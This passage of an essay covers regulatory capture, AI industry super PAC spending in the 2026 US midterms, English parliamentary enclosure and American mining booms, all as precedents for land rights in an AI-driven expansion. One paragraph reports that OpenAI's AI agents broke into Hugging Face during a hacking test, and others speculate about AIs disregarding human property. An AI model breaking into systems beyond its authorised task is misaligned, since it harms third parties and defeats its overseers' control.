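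Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak from strong capture. Suppose an air-quality rule produces $10 billion in benefits and costs $4 billion to follow. If industry influence reduces the benefits by $3 billion, the public still gains $3 billion, and capture is weak. If influence reduces them by $7 billion, the public would be better off without the rule, and capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. The distinction matters for land-use rules because builders could cite any sign of capture as a reason to abolish permits, even when the permits still protected people.

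The Minerals Management Service is the closest precedent for an agency overseeing an industrial expansion on public land. It leased the US seabed to oil companies, collected royalties and regulated the drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, it became a standard example of a captured agency. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry did influence it, but so did voters and members of Congress, who had given it aims that could conflict. An agency that had to lease desert to robot factories, raise revenue from them and protect the land could face the same conflict without any lobbying.

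### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry made its largest attempt so far to choose its own regulators in the US midterm elections of November 2026. It worked mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but cannot give money directly to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

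The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million together. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections.

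| Race | Leading the Future's camp | Public First's camp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
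| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

In the New York primary, Leading the Future clearly tried to punish a legislator. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes developers of the most powerful AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future helped to defeat him, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

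In South Carolina, the money became a campaign issue. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Sledge had found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, so its results were not due to a lack of money.

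The groups' overall win rates are a poor measure of their influence. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC and a model for the AI groups, claimed to have won about 92 percent of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

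Supporting safe winners can still buy goodwill, so these losses don't prove that the money had no effect. Voters may not have been rejecting AI companies specifically. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of respondents named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The industry could also afford to spend far more, since the $79 million was about 0.01 percent of what the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI this year.

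### The contest over state and federal law

The industry's main legislative aim has been to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order could not repeal any of them, and New York's governor signed another, the RAISE Act, about a week later.

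A national rulebook isn't necessarily against the public interest. Following fifty sets of rules is expensive, especially for small companies, and a strict federal law could protect people in states without an AI law. The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is therefore in dispute. The third part is easier to establish, at least for intent. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and investors as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them. But the Senate vote shows that Congress did not make the change the industry wanted in 2025.

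Trump's position is harder to explain as capture. In September 2026, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump responded that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). He may be rejecting regulation the industry asked for because he is more worried about China than about pleasing the industry. Some companies might also benefit from regulation. If new rules cost $50 million a year to follow, a large developer could easily pay, but a new competitor might give up. Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of barrier.

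This suspicion also applies to a federal bill that Anthropic circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), organisations would not need a licence to evaluate models. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

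The draft shows that an AI company was trying to write the rules for its own industry. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because Congress has not adopted it and companies often send legislators draft laws. Carpenter and Moss count news coverage among the existing protections against capture, along with court review and public comment periods, and in this case publication brought objections before the bill had become law.

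Later proposals have moved away from what Leading the Future wants. In November, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act with a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. California also proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). After the Democrats' victory, Hashim judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

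### Evidence that regulators are still independent

Several agencies have acted against the largest AI companies. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Also in October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026).

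California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that a break-in by the company's AI agents in July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Brockman's donations did not protect his company from these actions, but none has yet produced a penalty, and regulators could still settle on easy terms.

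The industry also shows signs of close ties to the government. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, include executives at the venture capital firm of David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. Fortune reported that OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army Secretary. The Army buys AI but does not regulate it, so his move is more relevant to military contracts than to regulatory capture.

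Most of this evidence concerns laws about AI models. Counties, state utility commissions and land agencies would mostly decide where robot factories could go, and they get much less attention from the national press. An industry that failed to control Congress might still sway a three-member commission that sets power-line routes.

### If AI does the lobbying

Regulators were already receiving large numbers of automated comments before today's AI systems existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student who supported net neutrality had submitted more than 7 million.

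How AI would change the balance between industry and objectors is mostly conjecture. Cheaper comments alone would not solve Olson's problem. Suppose one more comment changes the chance that the $1 billion rule passes by one in a million. A comment in favour is then worth $1,000 to the firm, while a comment against is worth a thousandth of a cent to someone the rule would cost $10. A self-interested person would not submit that comment even if AI could write it for a penny.

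Cheaper expertise could help objectors more than it helps the firm. If fighting the rule takes $5 million worth of lawyers and economists, 500,000 people must each give $10, but only 5,000 would need to if AI did the same work for $50,000. The firm could already afford the $5 million, so the saving would matter less to it. Saline Township might have kept fighting its data centre if a legal defence had been that cheap. But a developer could also use AI to sue every township that refused its project, and whichever side had more computing power might produce better arguments.

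More lawsuits could also overwhelm the courts, since AI would not automatically provide more judges. The delays would help whoever benefited from the existing situation. In Ohio that would often be the landowner, but in states with quick-take it would usually be the utility.

Regulators will probably need AI too if builders submit thousands of applications, too many for human staff to read. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of its AI systems for $1. An agency that relied on such a system could find itself using a company's AI to judge that company's own projects. The company might deliberately bias the system's advice, threaten to withdraw the system, or learn from it what the agency was planning. The low price does not prove that any of this will happen.

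The system could also favour the industry without anyone intending it, for example if its training had taught it to treat faster construction as an obvious benefit. This would resemble Kwak's cultural capture, but it would fail Carpenter and Moss's test because the industry had not deliberately caused it. An agency could look for such bias by giving the same application to systems from competing suppliers and having its own experts review a random sample. Comparing systems would work less well if they all shared the same bias, so the agency would still need experts who could judge an application without AI.

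## What English enclosure did to land rights

Landowners in eighteenth-century England sat in Parliament, so they didn't need to capture a regulator. From 1711, a county MP generally needed an income of £600 a year from land. Over three centuries, Parliament passed thousands of enclosure acts, which replaced shared rights over farmland with separate private holdings. Supporters said this would make the land more productive. Supporters of an AI-directed expansion might make the same argument for turning a ranch into a factory.

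### Open fields and commons

In 1750, people in more than a third of English parishes did not hold land as private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. A farmer owned strips scattered across several large open fields, usually three. After the harvest, his neighbours could graze their animals on his strips, so he couldn't fence a strip or sow a winter crop without their agreement. Villagers met to schedule the use of the fields and to set "stints", limits on how many animals people could graze. Poorer families gleaned the grain left on the ground, as Rosenman describes in *On Enclosure Acts and the Commons*.

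Most villages also had a common, often heath, marsh or rough grass. Campop (2025), a group of population historians at Cambridge, explains that the lord of the manor technically owned the soil, but anyone with common rights could pasture animals there. Some people could also cut turf or gorse for fuel, or dig clay and sand. The lord could not lawfully shut out people with these rights, so his title to the common was much weaker than the Utah rancher's title to her valley.

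Not everyone who used a common had a right to do so. Common rights usually belonged to a particular farm or cottage, and its owner could prove them from deeds or the records of the manor court. Other villagers could rely only on custom. They and their parents had always grazed a cow there, and nobody had stopped them. In 1607 a court ruled in *Gateward's Case* that people could not claim grazing rights merely because they lived in a village. In 1788 another court ruled in *Steel v Houghton* that the poor had no general right to glean.

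### How Stanwell lost its commons

Stanwell, a parish west of London, had about 1,621 acres of open fields and meadows and 505 acres of commons. *The village labourer, 1760-1832* (Hammond and Hammond, 1912) traces the parish's enclosure through the records of Parliament.

The lord of the manor, the vicar and the largest owners first petitioned for an enclosure act in December 1766. Cottagers petitioned against it, saying that they could graze cattle on the commons all year without limit and that the lord had already fenced off part of the moors for himself. Some of them had pulled the fence down, and he was suing them. They feared that the bill would leave their rights to commissioners "unqualified to judge of the same". Several wealthy owners and people from eleven other parishes also objected. The House of Commons rejected the bill by 34 votes to 17, and farmers paraded along Pall Mall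 with cockades in their hats.

The lord of the manor tried again in 1789. By then the usual practice was to require the consent of the owners of about three-quarters or four-fifths of the land, measured by value. Promoters had to list every owner, the value of each holding, and whether the owner agreed. At Stanwell, the land and rights involved were worth £2,929 a year:

| Position of the owners | Annual value | Share of the total |
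|---|---|---|
| Consented | About £2,468 | 84 percent |
| Did not sign, but made no objection | £220 | 8 percent |
| Refused | £165 | 6 percent |
| Could not be found | £76 | 3 percent |

This method gave rich owners most of the votes. In a village where one man had land worth £800 a year and forty others each had land worth £5 a year, he would hold 80 percent of the value and could outvote all forty. Villagers with no land or provable rights had no vote.

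The bill became law in May 1789. It appointed three commissioners, each paid two guineas a day, to hear everyone's claims and divide the land. Their decisions were final, except that people could still go to court over title. A surveyor mapped the parish, and in 1792 the commissioners published their award, the document that listed each new holding.

| Recipient | Land | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sir William Gibbons and the other lords of the manor | 31½ acres | Ownership of the common's soil |
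| The same lords | 490 acres | Their farmland and common rights |
| Edmund Hill | 400 acres | His farmland and common rights |
| Henry Bullock | 100 acres | His farmland and common rights |
| 79 small owners | From about 360 square yards to 9 acres each | Common rights for 55 of them, strips for the other 24 |
| A fund for the poor | 30 acres | Rent went to people with little property who received no land |
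| Buyers at auction | 123 acres | The £2,512 they paid covered expenses |

Hill also bought 117 of the acres sold at auction. New owners then had to fence their plots, which ended shared grazing for good.

The lords received only a sixteenth of the commons for owning the soil. The commissioners divided most of the rest among people with common rights, treating those rights as valuable property. But they compensated the owner of a cottage, not the family living in it. Of the 66 cottages that earned their owners land, 16 belonged to Bullock and 8 to Gibbons. A tenant in one of those 24 cottages lost the grazing, and the landlord received the plot. Opponents of the first bill had counted nearly 100 cottages with grazing rights. The commissioners may have rejected about a third of these, although some cottages could have disappeared in the meantime.

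### From unanimous consent to a majority by value

UK Parliament counts 5,265 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, of which 3,828 passed between 1750 and 1819. By its figures, the acts covered about 6.8 million acres, or just over a fifth of England, an average of about 1,300 acres each. Historians reconstructed the total acreage, and a minister told the Commons in 1911 that his department had no record of the acreage before 1845 (Hansard, 1911).

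Owners also enclosed much land without Parliament. McCloskey estimates in *The enclosure of open fields* that there were at least as many voluntary agreements as acts. But enclosing a whole parish by agreement required every owner's consent, which was difficult to get where there were many small owners. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* describes how Parliament replaced unanimity with the three-quarters rule.

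In Calabresi and Melamed's later terms, Parliament moved small owners from a property rule to a liability rule. An owner who had been able to veto an enclosure could now only collect compensation, in land rather than money.

Parliament did not always apply even the three-quarters rule. In 1770 it enclosed Simpson, in Buckinghamshire, although owners of about 39 percent of the land by value had not consented. Opponents had stopped an earlier bill in the House of Lords. One of them, John Goodman, had told the promoters that "he would lose his Life before he would lose his Land". Mary Etheridge had objected that she was a woman with nobody to look after her fencing.

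### Who paid for enclosure

Etheridge had good reason to worry about the cost. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) cites an estimate of at least £12 an acre for lawyers, surveyors, commissioners, roads and fences. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres would have owed £240, almost five times his annual income. The acts for Stanwell and Simpson let owners mortgage their new land to help pay, but only up to £2 an acre.

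A farmer who couldn't borrow the rest might have to sell. At Simpson, Elizabeth Mead said before the act passed that she would sell once the parish was enclosed. The law would have respected her title throughout, and she would still have ended up without land.

Tithe owners, who were entitled to a tenth of a parish's farm produce, did much better. The rector of Simpson received a seventh of the remaining land in place of his tithes, and the other owners had to fence it for him. The act also released him from his duty to keep a bull and a boar for the parish.

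The 1793 act for Wakefield, a Yorkshire coal town, shows what a powerful owner with an industrial business could obtain. The Duke of Leeds kept his right to mine under the land that the commissioners gave to others. If his mines damaged their land, they were entitled to compensation, but everyone who had received part of the commons had to pay it, and the duke did not. The cement company in *Boomer*, by contrast, had to pay for its own pollution. On one moor, the new owners could not build for 20, 40 or 60 years without the duke's consent, so that he could work his colliery more easily.

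Some people in Wakefield had built on the common without permission. Those who had been there for 20 years could stay, but more recent arrivals might have to buy the ground under their homes or lose it to someone else. The act exempted the duke's colliery buildings from this rule, however new they were. In some places this affected whole settlements. When the Commons debated enclosing Kingsclere in 1842, an opponent warned that the bill would turn people out of 200 cottages on the common (Hansard, *Kingsclere Inclosure*).

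### Whether enclosure raised output

Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer compared 1,163 parishes that Parliament enclosed between 1750 and 1830 with about 2,500 that it did not. Many of the other parishes had already enclosed some land by agreement and had less to gain from an act, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Local MPs sat on the committees that examined enclosure bills, and some committees were stricter than others. The researchers used this variation. For each parish, they calculated how often bills from the nearest 350 parishes had passed, leaving out the parish itself. A parish in a lenient area was more likely to be enclosed, for reasons that had little to do with its own soil or farmers.

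They estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent, though the margin of error runs from roughly 8 to 82 percent. The figure applies only to parishes whose decision depended on their chance of success in Parliament. For the average parish, they estimate an effect about three-quarters smaller, which would be 10 or 11 percent. When they left out the nearest 100 parishes as well, the effect began to fall towards zero. This could mean that something else about the local area explains part of the result, or that distant parishes are a poor guide to how strict the local MPs were.

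The economic historian Robert Allen found much less. In 1982 he compared enclosed and open farms among 231 that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had visited between 1768 and 1770. He found no significant difference in productivity, and yields were slightly lower on enclosed land. He later estimated that enclosure raised wheat yields by 1.9 percent. His comparisons do not correct for earlier, piecemeal enclosures, and all we know about how Young chose the farms is that he met some of the farmers at York races.

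Heldring and colleagues found that rents rose by about 25 percent after enclosure. If land earned 30 percent of national income, as McCloskey assumed, that implies a productivity gain of about 7.5 percent. But Allen thought the higher rents were mostly income that tenants used to keep, in which case the productivity gain was smaller. Enclosure probably raised output, though historians still dispute by how much, and landowners received much of the gain.

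The evidence that ownership became more unequal is stronger. Heldring and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. The average parish scored 0.74, and enclosure raised the score by about 0.22. After enclosure, three families owned 63 percent of the parish of Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire. The measure covers only people who owned or rented a plot, so it leaves out landless labourers who had used the commons.

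### What the commoners lost

Tan's *'The Bull is Half the Herd'* reports that a cow could be worth up to half a labourer's annual wage. Open fields and commons made it practical for a poor family to keep one without a field of its own. Tan finds that small cow-keepers lost out even when enclosure gave them some land. At Stanwell, owners received between a quarter of an acre and a little over an acre for a cottage, but a cow needed two or three acres of grass and hay.

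The historian Jane Humphries argued in 1990 that women and children had done much of the work of tending cows, gathering fuel and gleaning. When families lost access to the land, they depended more heavily on men's wages. In *Commoners* (1993), Jeanette Neeson found that small landholders in Northamptonshire gave up their land faster in villages that were being enclosed than in those that stayed open. She argued that common rights had supported many people who depended only partly on wages.

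Some landowners saw that independence as a problem. In 1744 a critic complained that Stanwell's cottagers lived off their animals, "some of them doing without any work at all", and that those who did take jobs were lazy.

Other historians think that Humphries and Neeson exaggerate how many labourers had anything to lose. Leigh Shaw-Taylor argued in 2001 that by the late eighteenth century few labourers in lowland England had common rights or kept cows. At Stanwell, spending on poor relief rose sharply after the enclosure, but it was rising across the country. Victoria County History's *Stanwell* (1962) concludes that the Hammonds were probably right that enclosure hurt the poor, but that nobody can prove it directly. It also reports that rents rose quickly and that turnips and new grasses did well in the old open fields.

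### What enclosure suggests about the three positions

The people who carried out enclosure mostly followed the law. The historian William Tate found that the commissioners were scrupulous, and most scholars now agree that there was little corruption. E. P. Thompson still called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", because property owners had written the rules. Both descriptions can be true, because a commissioner could honestly apply a rule that counted a landlord's deed and ignored a tenant's forty years of grazing.

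This supports the first position for people with title. Even the owner of a single cottage got something, and the largest owners gained a lot. But enclosure counts against Assadi's argument that taking property from a weak group frightens everyone else. Landowners kept investing, and Heldring and colleagues found better roads and more agricultural patents in enclosed parishes. A cottager's loss of the right to cut gorse gave a man with a deed to 400 acres no reason to fear for his own land. If AIs saw human ownership as a different kind of right from their own, they could likewise abolish it without worrying about their own property.

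Some small owners were in the second position. They received land but had to sell it because they couldn't afford to fence it, much as a high land tax could force the rancher to sell her valley.

The third position gets the most support, since Parliament changed the rules whenever the need for unanimous consent blocked enclosure. The same method could work against ranchers. Suppose a hundred ranchers each own $1 million of land in a valley where an AI-run company owns $300 million. The company would own three-quarters of the land by value, enough under Parliament's usual rule to reorganise the whole valley without any rancher's consent.

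Parliament became much more protective of commons after it extended the vote and city-dwellers began to campaign for open space. In 1874 the City of London won a court case against landowners who had fenced off parts of Epping Forest. The City could sue because it owned a nearby cemetery whose land carried common rights. Two years later, a new act restricted enclosures to those that would benefit the neighbourhood. By then there was little common land left to enclose, so landowners gave up much less than they would have a century earlier.

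### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some writers on AI have compared enclosure to what might happen once machines can do all the work. They argue that AIs would no longer want people's labour but would still want their land. This would be worse than enclosure in one respect, because the new factories in a fully automated economy would not need the people who lost their land. Villagers who lost the commons could still work for wages, and people who left enclosed parishes were more likely to move to industrial areas.

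But enclosure served people who already owned most of the land and controlled Parliament, where they voted themselves more land. An AI-directed expansion might act against landowners. The rancher holds title to her valley, so her legal position is closer to Sir William Gibbons's than to his cottagers'. About two-thirds of American households own their homes, so a legislature that weakened title would threaten many of its own voters. This protection would weaken if AI-run companies bought most of the land, or if governments stopped depending on voters.

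*A Model of Enclosures* (Baker and Conning, 2026) lists several possible triggers for the privatisation of shared land, including population density, better technology, the cost of enclosing, and shifts in bargaining power. Robot factories would greatly increase what builders could earn from land, and AI could make surveying and legal work cheap. Both would make it more tempting to take over land that people use without owning.

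The people most like the cottagers today are those who rely on land they don't own. The rancher is one of them if she grazes her cattle on federal land. Her neighbours may depend on clean air, a quiet road or a trail across public land, and a change in zoning or agency rules could take these away, usually without compensation. The neighbours could protect some of these benefits now by turning them into recorded property rights. For example, a town could pay the rancher for a conservation easement, a permanent and legally enforceable limit on building in her valley. A government could still take the easement by eminent domain, but it would have to pay the town.

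## What resource booms did to land rights

Parliament took three centuries to enclose England's common land, but a gold strike can make land valuable within months, often before anyone has settled who owns the minerals under it. An AI-directed expansion could be just as sudden for people whose land companies had never wanted. Four American mining booms show how the law treated people who were already using the land. Two groups lost almost everything, one won in court, and one regained its rights after more than thirty years.

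### Cherokee land in Georgia

The Cherokee Nation held its land in common, under treaties with the United States. *A map of that part of Georgia occupied by the Cherokee Indians*, an 1831 survey in the Library of Congress, shows that about 4.4 million acres of it lay within the borders Georgia claimed. In 1802 the federal government promised Georgia that it would buy the tribes' land there once it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The Cherokee refused to sell, and in 1827 they set up a constitutional government.

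Georgia moved against the Cherokee before the gold rush began. A law of December 1828, reproduced in GAGenWeb's *Georgia Legislative Acts*, put Cherokee territory under state law, cancelled the Cherokee's own laws from June 1830, and barred Cherokee people from testifying in cases involving white people. The first documented report of gold appeared in August 1829, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Gold Rush*, and by the next spring 4,000 miners were working along a single creek.

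At first, the Cherokee and Georgia governments both wanted the gold for the public. An 1825 Cherokee resolution held that all mines belonged to the nation and that a discoverer could receive a quarter of the net proceeds (Goodman 2018, *Gold and the Public in the Nineteenth-Century Gold Rushes*). Georgia's governor, George Gilmer, claimed the same gold for his state and wanted to spend it on roads, rivers and schools. In December 1830, Georgia made unauthorised digging punishable by four years' hard labour.

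A state judge, Augustin Clayton, ruled this law invalid in 1831. The case concerned a Cherokee man whom the state had arrested for digging gold on Cherokee land. Clayton reasoned that the Cherokee had once owned the gold, so Georgia had to produce a deed showing that they had given it up, and he had "looked for it in vain". Gilmer ordered the militia to keep making arrests. That November, the legislature declined to give Clayton another term.

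Gilmer lost his own post the same year to Wilson Lumpkin, who promised to give away the gold land by lottery. Georgia divided the gold districts into 40-acre lots, and 133,000 people entered the 1832 draw for 35,000 of them. The state distributed the rest of the territory in 160-acre lots, for a fee of $18 each. According to the Georgia Archives' *1832 Land Lottery*, those eligible were mainly white Georgians who had lived in the state for three years. Anyone living in Cherokee territory was ineligible. Winners could not make full use of their land until the Cherokee had gone, so the lottery gave tens of thousands of Georgian families a personal interest in removal.

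The Cherokee also went to the US Supreme Court, which dismissed their first case in 1831 for lack of jurisdiction. The second involved Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without the licence it required of white residents. In *Worcester v Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the Cherokee Nation was a distinct community in whose territory Georgia's laws "can have no force" (quoted in CUNY Pressbooks' *Case Summary Worcester v. Georgia*).

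Georgia ignored the ruling, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. He told a friend that the decision "has fell still born". Worcester left prison in January 1833, after giving up the fight and accepting a pardon.

The Indian Removal Act of 1830 had already authorised Jackson to negotiate treaties that would move tribes west of the Mississippi. In 1835 a minority of the Cherokee signed one, formally selling all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. Most of the nation opposed it. The Senate ratified it by 31 votes to 15, and one supporter switching sides would have defeated it. The army began rounding up about 19,000 Cherokee in May 1838. *Trails of Tears, Plural* (Humanities, 2024) gives estimates of between 4,000 and 5,000 deaths in detention camps, on the journey or soon afterwards.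 By the early 1840s, miners were struggling to make a living from Georgia's gold.

### Whether removal was a costly mistake

Cherokee removal is an obvious problem for the argument that powerful groups have selfish reasons to respect weaker groups' property. Guive Assadi replies that it was a mistake even from the American government's point of view. President Thomas Jefferson had encouraged tribes to give up hunting for modern farming, expecting that they would then need much less land and the government could take the rest without harming them. Assadi thinks this policy was working well with the Cherokee until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, a change Assadi blames on racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers out. Other tribes then had less reason to believe American promises, which made later wars worse.

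Historians see more continuity between the two presidents. Prucha (1969), in *Andrew Jackson's Indian Policy*, defended Jackson against the charge that he simply hated Indians, and called his outlook "essentially Jeffersonian". The essay in Humanities, whose author considers removal a genocide, also traces the policy to Jefferson, who proposed in 1803 that eastern tribes exchange their land for territory across the Mississippi. Jefferson's peaceful methods were not very gentle either. In a letter that year, he hoped that influential Indians would run up debts at government trading posts, so that they would give up land to pay them. UT Austin's *Indian Removal* describes assimilation and removal as conflicting policies that had coexisted since Jefferson's presidency. Jackson's choice of removal was less of a departure than Assadi suggests, although he did settle which policy would win.

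Prucha agrees with Assadi that the government was too weak to protect the Cherokee. He argues that it could not have kept a large enough army on their borders, and that defending them would have meant a direct confrontation with Georgia. Yet the government found thousands of soldiers to deport them and other tribes. Guarding the land indefinitely would have been harder than clearing it once, but a shortage of soldiers does not explain why the government helped the settlers.

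Removal was expensive. Treuer reports in *The Ethnic Cleansing of Native Americans*, a review of the historian Claudio Saunt's book *Unworthy Republic*, that the government spent $75 million expelling eastern tribes. In 1836 this took 40 percent of the federal budget. According to Adams, in *Caloosahatchee Massacre*, the war against the Seminoles in Florida cost an estimated $40 million, and more than 1,400 regular soldiers died in it. But the government also earned nearly $80 million in the 1830s by selling Native land, and in the 1840s that land produced 16 percent of the country's cotton. Removal may have been a bad bargain for the country as a whole, but the planters who got the land benefited greatly.

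Assadi's theory also predicts that taking one group's property will frighten other owners. Georgia's claim to Cherokee gold in 1830 did frighten the Cherokee, whose newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix, warned in *Georgia Claims Cherokee's Gold, 1830* that the state could just as properly take everything else they had. But northern bankers still lent heavily to planters on the seized land. The owners who lost trust were other tribes, who had too little power to make the government regret the seizures. As with English enclosure, owners in a different legal category kept investing.

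### Gold miners in California

James Marshall found gold in California in January 1848, a few days before Mexico ceded the territory to the United States. Native people lived on most of the gold land, which the federal government claimed. Mexico had granted some of this land to private owners as ranches. The American military governor abolished Mexican mining law that February, and Congress passed no replacement for 18 years. Miners on federal land were technically trespassers. The governor considered charging them rent but decided he had too few soldiers to collect it.

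The miners made their own law at camp meetings, which set the size of a claim and how many claims one person could hold. A miner who stopped working a claim usually lost it. The economist John Umbeck later argued that these rules tended towards equal shares because most miners had guns, so taking more than an equal share would have meant a damaging fight. His argument resembles Assadi's account of why AIs would respect each other's property. But the rules protected only people whom the camp accepted. Many camps excluded Mexican or Chinese miners, and hardly any recognised that Native people had owned the land first.

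Courts and Congress then legalised what the miners had done. In 1853 California's Supreme Court held that the United States had chosen to let anyone mine gold on its public land. The federal Mining Act of 1866 opened mineral land to exploration and accepted the camps' rules. The 1872 act, which is still in force, let miners buy land for $2.50 or $5 an acre, and it charges no royalty on the metal. Goodman found that Australian governments, which also claimed the gold, had to make concessions too. After miners rebelled at Ballarat in 1854, Victoria replaced a licence costing thirty shillings a month with one costing a pound a year, and gave licence holders the vote.

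California's gold rush suggests that public ownership of land might not let governments control an AI-directed expansion. The gold land was public, but thousands of people occupied it before officials could set terms, and by then taking it back would have been difficult and unpopular. Governments today have far more police and much better records, so builders could not seize a desert unnoticed, but they might still gain an advantage by starting work before the rules were ready.

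Some private owners did better than the government. In 1859 California's Supreme Court ruled against a company mining on an estate owned by John C. Frémont, who had run for president three years earlier. Judge Stephen Field called the idea that miners could dig up someone else's fields "shocking to all our ideas of the rights of property". Many owners of Mexican ranches were less fortunate. An 1851 law made them prove their titles to a federal commission. The process took 17 years on average, and legal fees forced some owners to sell land even though they won.

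After the California gold rush began in 1848, the state's Native population fell from about 150,000 to about 30,000 by the early 1870s, through disease, hunger, forced labour and killing. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that settlers, militias and soldiers killed about 9,500 to 16,000 Native Californians from 1846 to 1873. An 1850 state law allowed white people to force Native people to work, and prevented courts from convicting a white man on Native testimony. Federal negotiators signed 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852 that would have reserved more than 7 million acres for the tribes, but the Senate rejected them and kept them secret until 1905. In 1964 the government agreed to pay about $29 million to settle claims for the lost land, which was less than 50 cents an acre.

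### The farmers who stopped hydraulic mining

As the easy gold ran out, companies began washing away whole hillsides with water cannon. *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co* (US Circuit Court for the District of California, 1884) describes the process. One eight-inch nozzle fired 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour. The water carried gravel through sluices that caught the gold, then into the rivers. Mines along the Yuba River had already washed out more than 100 million cubic yards, and about 700 million remained.

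The debris raised the bed of the lower Yuba above the surrounding land. It buried every riverside farm in an area two miles wide and twelve miles long. The city of Marysville survived behind levees, which its taxpayers had to keep raising. Edwards Woodruff owned a block of buildings there and two farms partly buried by debris. In 1882 he sued the mining companies in federal court for nuisance.

The companies argued that Congress had authorised their work in 1866, that miners' customs allowed it, and that they had been dumping debris long enough to acquire a right to do so. Judge Lorenzo Sawyer rejected all three arguments in January 1884. Congress could let miners use federal land, but this did not entitle them to damage other people's land. Even a state law that expressly allowed the dumping would have been unconstitutional, because it would have taken the farmers' property without compensation.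 The companies also stressed how much the state would lose if the mines closed. The court answered that "these are considerations with which we have nothing to do" (quoted in Legal Planet's *The First Federal Environmental Law Decision*, 2011). The judges in *Boomer* later took such losses into account.

Sawyer's injunction banned dumping debris in the rivers. Companies could still mine with water cannon if they contained the debris, but for most this cost too much. Some violated the injunction at first, and the court fined North Bloomfield $1,500 for contempt. The company later built works to hold the debris on its own land, and another judge then refused to stop it, according to a case on OpenJurist. The ruling did not cover the mountains of northern California, where hydraulic mining continued until the 1950s, according to Malakoff Diggins State Park's *The Sawyer Decision*. In the Sierra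 Nevada, the ruling largely ended a profitable industry.

The farmers had several advantages that the Cherokee lacked. Valley landowners and towns had organised an Anti-Debris Association, which paid for lawsuits and sent people to watch the mines. A single farmer could not easily have financed a case with 2,000 witnesses and 20,000 pages of testimony. Wheat was also worth more to California than gold by then, so a legislature that sided with the mines would have sacrificed one major industry to save another. The debris was also obstructing the rivers that carried trade to San Francisco.

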